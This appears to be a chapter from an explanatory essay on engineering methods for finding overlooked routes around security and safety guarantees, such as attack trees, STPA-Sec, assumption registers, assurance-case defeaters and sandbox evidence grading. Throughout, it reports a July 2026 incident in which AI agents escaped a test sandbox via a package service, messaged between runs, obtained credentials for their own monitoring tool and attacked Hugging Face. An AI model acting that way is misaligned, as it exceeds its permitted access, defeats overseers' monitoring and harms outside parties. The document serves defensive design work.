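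Post-quantum methods could also have undiscovered weaknesses. HAWK and SIKE were both designed to resist quantum computers, and both turned out to be weaker than their designers thought. Otto therefore thought agility, the ability to replace one method quickly with another, was a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single algorithm.

Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier, rather than several years from now as they had planned. Until then they are restricting access to the findings, keeping their methods secret and adding safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures protect people only until someone else makes the same discoveries. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing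 legitimate research will not stop adversaries from doing their own.

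## How designers look for outside routes

A count of the unknown flaws an attacker needs covers only the routes on the analyst's map, so designers also need ways to improve the map. Engineers in security and safety have developed several, and they fit into a procedure with four steps:

1. Write the guarantee as one sentence, with its exclusions.
2. Start from the loss, and ask what could cause it besides a failure of the barrier.
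3. List each assumption, with somebody responsible for it and a sign that would show it had failed.
4. Give the system to people who did not design it.

### One sentence with its exclusions

For the test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, the sentence might have read: "No sandbox can open a direct connection to the internet, but this does not cover traffic through the package service, messages between agents, or flaws in the software that runs the sandboxes." Readers could then see that there was no guarantee of keeping agents off the internet.

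The sentence is much easier to write with hindsight, but some of the exclusions were fairly easy to foresee. OpenAI's engineers had connected the package service themselves, and they could have checked whether the guarantee covered each thing a sandbox could reach.

The main drawback of stating exclusions beside a promise is commercial, because the promise looks weaker to buyers. Intel and AMD put their exclusions in technical papers, which many people who relied on the chips never saw.

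### Attack trees and the missing branch

An *attack tree* starts from an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of achieving it. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) drew one for opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. To learn the combination, the thief can find it written down or get it from someone who knows it. Each of these branches divides further.

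Most branches are alternatives, so reaching a goal costs as much as its cheapest branch. If a goal requires several steps, their costs are added. For example, to eavesdrop on the combination, the thief must listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. Suppose the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe now costs $80,000. The thief can then switch to another branch that costs $60,000, presumably by hiring thugs to make threats:

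- Before the pay rise, the cheapest attack costs min($20,000, $60,000) = $20,000.
- After it, the cheapest attack costs min($80,000, $60,000) = $60,000.

The pay rise makes the safe $40,000 more expensive to open. A smaller rise that brought the bribe to $60,000 would have had the same effect.

Suppose nobody changed the factory combination, and anyone can look it up in a $50 manual. The tree has no branch for this, so its answer is still $60,000 when the true answer is $50.

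If the listed costs are right, a forgotten alternative can only lower the true cost of the cheapest attack. The figure at the top of the tree is therefore an upper limit on that cost. The owner of the safe wants a lower limit, which the tree can't give unless it is complete. Acquisition path analysis in nuclear inspections has the same limitation.

Schneier advised giving the attack tree to someone else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary. He acknowledged that people might still forget an attack, but even an incomplete tree can correct misplaced priorities. His tree for the email encryption program PGP showed that longer keys hardly mattered, because it was far easier to record what the victim typed than to break the encryption.

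### From losses to unsafe commands

An attack tree can still lead people to think mainly about break-ins. William Young and Nancy Leveson's *STPA-Sec* begins with the losses that the system's owner can't accept. It adds deliberate attacks to the scope of STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a safety method for finding how inadequate control can cause accidents, even when every component works as designed.

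*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes hazard analysis in four stages. Analysts first list the losses and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people, organisations and software. For each command in the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

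Benninghoff (2016) applied the method to a bank account. The unacceptable losses were money disappearing from the account and private data leaking. One command was "credit", which adds money to the account. The table lists the four questions that analysts ask about a command, with invented answers for "credit".

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The bank doesn't give it when needed | A deposit arrives, but the balance stays the same |
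| The bank gives it when it shouldn't | The balance rises without a deposit |
| The bank gives it at the wrong time | The bank credits a cheque before receiving the money |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | A monthly payment continues after the agreement ends |

The third row leads to an old fraud, in which a customer pays in a forged cheque, withdraws the money and disappears before the bank discovers the forgery. The bank's passwords and encryption work as intended throughout, so an analyst who started with them might never examine the rule about how soon customers can withdraw money from a cheque they have paid in.

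Carnegie Mellon University's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026) describes how this changes the work of defenders and testers. Traditionally, defenders install a prescribed set of controls and testers look for ways to bypass them. In the newer approach, defenders design the system to enforce constraints, such as never paying out money the bank hasn't received, and testers try to make the system behave as harmfully as possible.

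The analysis still depends on the diagram. If nobody thinks of a package service as a way for agents to exchange messages, the diagram won't show that channel. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* follows data through the system, partly because the original method leaves out some problems that don't affect safety.

STPA also takes skill. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a government-funded project that had spent several years applying it to an important information system, with disappointing results. The project had fully addressed none of the 70 items in an industry standard and had not addressed 57 of them at all. Its engineers were talented and used the method's vocabulary, but they had no formal training, no experienced facilitator and no plan for carrying out the analysis.

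The standard appeared only in March 2025, so the project may have begun before then. Thomas and Young also helped develop these methods, so they have a reason to blame how people used the methods. Still, a team that skipped most of the steps provides little evidence about whether the method works.

### Recording assumptions and doubts

A designer can keep the assumptions in a simple register. For OpenAI's July environment, part of it might have looked like this:

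| Assumption | Responsible | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The package service only delivers packages | The team that runs the service | A file appears that no member of staff uploaded |
| Agents in separate runs can't communicate | The team that issues their credentials | One agent reads a file that another wrote |
| Agents can finish their tasks inside the environment | The people who chose the tasks | Many agents use all their time on tasks that no model has ever solved |

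The first sign appeared about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but a sign helps only if someone is responsible for acting on it.

Safety engineers keep a fuller record in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. A reason to doubt any part of the argument is called a *defeater*. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. Suppose the claim is that agents can't reach the internet, and the evidence is a test of the block on direct connections:

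- A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log of an agent's visit to an outside website.
- An *undermining* defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, for instance because engineers tested an older version of the sandbox.
- An *undercutting* defeater shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. The block may work perfectly while agents reach the internet through the package service.

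Most end runs correspond to undercutting defeaters, because the guarantee is true but doesn't justify the conclusion people drew from it. A reviewer who checks only the evidence for the guarantee will miss them.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a systematic, documented search for defeaters. One technique is to build a *countercase*, a full argument that the main claim is false. This is meant to offset *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe.

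The record should also show what happened to each doubt. The team may refute it, remove it by changing the system or the argument, or accept what remains as a residual risk. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain that if an investigation can't settle a doubt, the doubted claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the safety case's top-level claim.

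*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-page form for recording each doubt about a safety argument. The form covers what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team has responded. One example concerns a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that several sensors would be more reliable than one. But when the sensors were miscalibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors, and the drone took evasive action late in two of eight test flights. The proposed remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. The card lists the doubt as still open because some drones can't use this remedy and a risk of missing other aircraft remains.

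The form records the expertise of the people who raised a doubt but omits their names to protect their privacy. A team that uses it as an assumption register would need to add the name of the person responsible for monitoring each assumption.

Filling in forms takes time, and a long list of trivial doubts can make a weak argument look thorough. Gohar and colleagues call the selective recording of doubts "defeater hacking". They also found that several published defeaters amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work", which is too vague to investigate.

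Honest record-keeping can also make a system look worse. Barrett and colleagues calculated that if a claim depends on seven independent parts, each must be about 99.3 percent certain for the whole to be 95 percent certain. With 50 such parts, the overall certainty would be about 70 percent. Leaving 43 of them off the list would raise the calculated certainty back to 95 percent without making the system safer.

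### People who did not design it

Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism, and compare the critics to prosecutors, whose bias helps to balance that of the defence. The team first attacks its own argument, then people from elsewhere in the organisation do, and finally outsiders do. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review which found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. A person involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

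Outside review costs money and exposes confidential details, but a British defence project shows how much one team can miss. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply the same military equipment. Halfway through the assessment, one contractor had listed 46 hazards and the other 40, but only 22 were on both lists. One missed excessive vibration, and the other missed poor ventilation.

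Caseley and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many hazards both teams had missed. Biologists use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, return them to the lake and make a second catch. If half the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. For two lists of N<sub>1</sub> and N<sub>2</sub> hazards with N<sub>12</sub> in common, the estimated total is:

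N<sub>1</sub> × N<sub>2</sub> / N<sub>12</sub> = 46 × 40 / 22 ≈ 84

The contractors had found 64 different hazards between them, so about 20 were probably still missing. By the end of the assessment they had lists of 40 and 41, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 47, of which they had found 46. Some of this improvement came from dropping optional features, and some of the original differences between the lists came from the contractors' different designs.

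The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure one, their lists will agree closely and the estimate will be too low. The same problem would arise if two security teams used the same AI model to look for outside routes. It would be better to choose reviewers with different backgrounds, for example a network engineer, a building manager and somebody who has committed fraud.

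### Do these methods find more than checklists?

The evidence is limited. The British contractors used checklists along with HAZOP, a method of considering what would happen if each part of a process departed from its design. They still missed many hazards at first, so a checklist isn't enough, but the comparison doesn't show that another method would have done better.

The studies of STPA compare it with older engineering methods. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Those using STPA identified more software safety requirements than those using fault trees, which work backwards from an accident, or FMEA, which starts from the ways each component could fail. STPA also took these inexperienced analysts longer.

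Other results are mixed. In a review for a Finnish research centre, Teikari reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that older methods missed. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to the same system for preventing car collisions and got similar results. According to Mylius, two Google engineers who used STPA part-time for five months found defects, and finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That pilot suggests STPA is useful but doesn't show what the engineers would have found with a checklist.

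None of these studies tested whether starting from the loss helps people find more ways around a security guarantee, so the case for it rests mainly on logic. A checklist contains only routes that somebody has already thought of, and many end runs have used a route nobody had listed. For familiar mistakes, such as an unchanged factory password, a checklist probably still takes the least effort.

### What a sandbox test shows

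Before releasing a system, designers often run it in a sandbox, and it is easy to read too much into a good result. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, set out what such a test entitles them to claim. They can say that a particular system had a particular property in the situations they ran, given the sandbox, the safeguards and the way they measured it. To extend that claim to the outside world, they need to justify six kinds of assumption:

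- *Fidelity*: the sandbox reproduces the parts of the world that matter, such as physical contact or network delays.
- *Coverage*: the tests include the relevant events and attackers.
- *Observability*: the monitors can record what happened.
- *Containment*: there is a limit to the harm possible during the test.
- *Transfer*: there is good reason to expect similar results outside.
- *Governance*: somebody suitable reviews the records and uses them in the decision.

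Singh and colleagues grade 15 kinds of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong. A claim can get no higher grade than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. They applied the rule to four hypothetical test set-ups based on existing tools:

| What the designers tested | What they might want to claim | Weakest evidence | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software in a simulator | It is safe on city streets | Timing on real hardware, comparison with real roads | Weak |
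| An attack detector at an experimental water plant | It will protect another plant | Whether the attacks and results carry over | Weak |
| An AI agent using simulated tools | It is safe with real accounts | Whether permissions would contain it | Absent |
| A robot arm in simulation | It is safe beside people | Contact forces, timing, response to attacks | Weak |

A million more simulated tasks wouldn't raise the AI agent's grade, because none would show what happens when it has access to a real account. The designers could still claim that it completed the recorded tasks with the tools it had.

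The grades are judgements, not probabilities that a system is safe. Strong evidence of every kind might still not be enough. Like attack trees, the rule is also limited by what designers remember to include. If they forget a kind of evidence that the claim needs, they may grade the claim too highly, because adding the missing item can only lower the grade or leave it unchanged.

Singh and colleagues warn that protective controls can fail together if they share a sensor, a clock or a source of authority. A robot and its safety monitor might use the same camera, so an object that fools one could fool both. An attacker who changes a shared clock could make old measurements look current to several alarms. An emergency stop is no help if its command waits in the same blocked queue as the robot's other instructions. In OpenAI's case, the agents obtained credentials for the tool that was supposed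 to monitor them.

### Limiting the damage from routes nobody finds

The simplest way for designers to reduce the harm from a route they don't know about is to put less behind the barrier. If a bank halves the cash in its vault, it halves the most a thief can take, whether the thief comes through the door or the floor. Likewise, OpenAI's agents would have gained less if the computers they attacked had held fewer stored secrets. But the bank then needs more frequent deliveries, which thieves could also attack, and engineers have to request access they used to have all the time.

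Removing a permitted connection closes every route through it, including those nobody has found, as an offline package store would have done for OpenAI. Researchers then have to wait for somebody to add the packages they need, and if the wait is too long, they may be tempted to make an unofficial connection.

A bank can also watch for the loss itself by counting the money every morning, which will reveal a theft even if no door or window alarm went off. On a computer network, defenders can leave a fake password where no honest user would need it and raise an alarm if anyone tries it. Counting takes work, and innocent people sometimes set off the alarm by trying a fake password. The bigger limitation is that the warning may come too late. A bank can perhaps recover stolen money, but defenders can't undo the theft of a secret.

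Barrett and colleagues identified a related difficulty with AI, where developers may promise to watch for new kinds of attack after releasing a model but can't be confident of recognising one that nobody has imagined. The developers would then have to estimate how much risk that uncertainty adds, which is hard for the same reason. Barrett and colleagues suggest that one answer is to put more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

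Recovering from an attack requires preparation. For a sandbox escape, Singh and colleagues list four steps: stopping the job, cancelling its access, replacing stored secrets and rebuilding the system from a clean copy. They also want designers to test an emergency stop under realistic conditions and record what triggered it, how long it took and what state the machinery ended in. Backups and drills cost money, and a false alarm can halt useful work. An emergency account that can stop everything is also attractive to attackers, so it needs its own protection.

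Outsiders may notice a route before the designers do. A company can publish an address for reports, promise not to sue people who investigate in good faith, and pay for useful discoveries. It then needs staff to sort through the reports, many of which will be wrong, and it has to fix the real problems before others exploit them.

A reporting address alone might not have helped Hugging Face in July, because the company didn't know whose agents were attacking it. Companies that test AI agents could also publish the internet addresses their test machines use, so victims can look up the address an attack comes from. Agents working through somebody else's computer would still be hard to trace.

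### When to stop listing assumptions

The search for assumptions can go on indefinitely. The bank assumes its floor is solid, which depends on the builder having used good concrete, which in turn depends on the inspector having been honest. Even the register works only if the people named in it notice the warning signs. No team can check all of this, so it needs a rule for when to stop.

One rule is to ignore attacks that would cost the attacker more than they could bring in. Schneier suggested that the owner of a safe containing $100,000 may need to worry only about attacks that cost less than that. The rule works against thieves but not against a government that wants to cause damage whatever the cost. Costs also change, as they did for attacks on the memory bus.

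A team can also stop when additional reviewers find almost nothing new. Capture–recapture can roughly test for this, provided the reviewers are different. If time runs out first, Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking the remaining doubts by how likely they are to be right, how much damage they would do to the argument and how much work they would take to resolve.

The nuclear industry uses a *design basis threat*, an official description of the attackers that a site must be able to withstand. In the United States, the description for nuclear power plants includes a well-trained armed group, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Many of the details are secret. Plant owners don't have to design their plants to withstand an attack by an enemy state. The description gives inspectors a definite standard to test against and sets the limits of the owner's responsibility.

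An attacker may be stronger than the design basis threat describes, and the description can go out of date. This is a particular problem for AI testing, because a company would have to describe what a model can do before running the tests meant to find out. The company could assume abilities well beyond those of the last model it tested and give the description an expiry date. Before the company tested a stronger model, someone would then have to decide whether the old description was still good enough.
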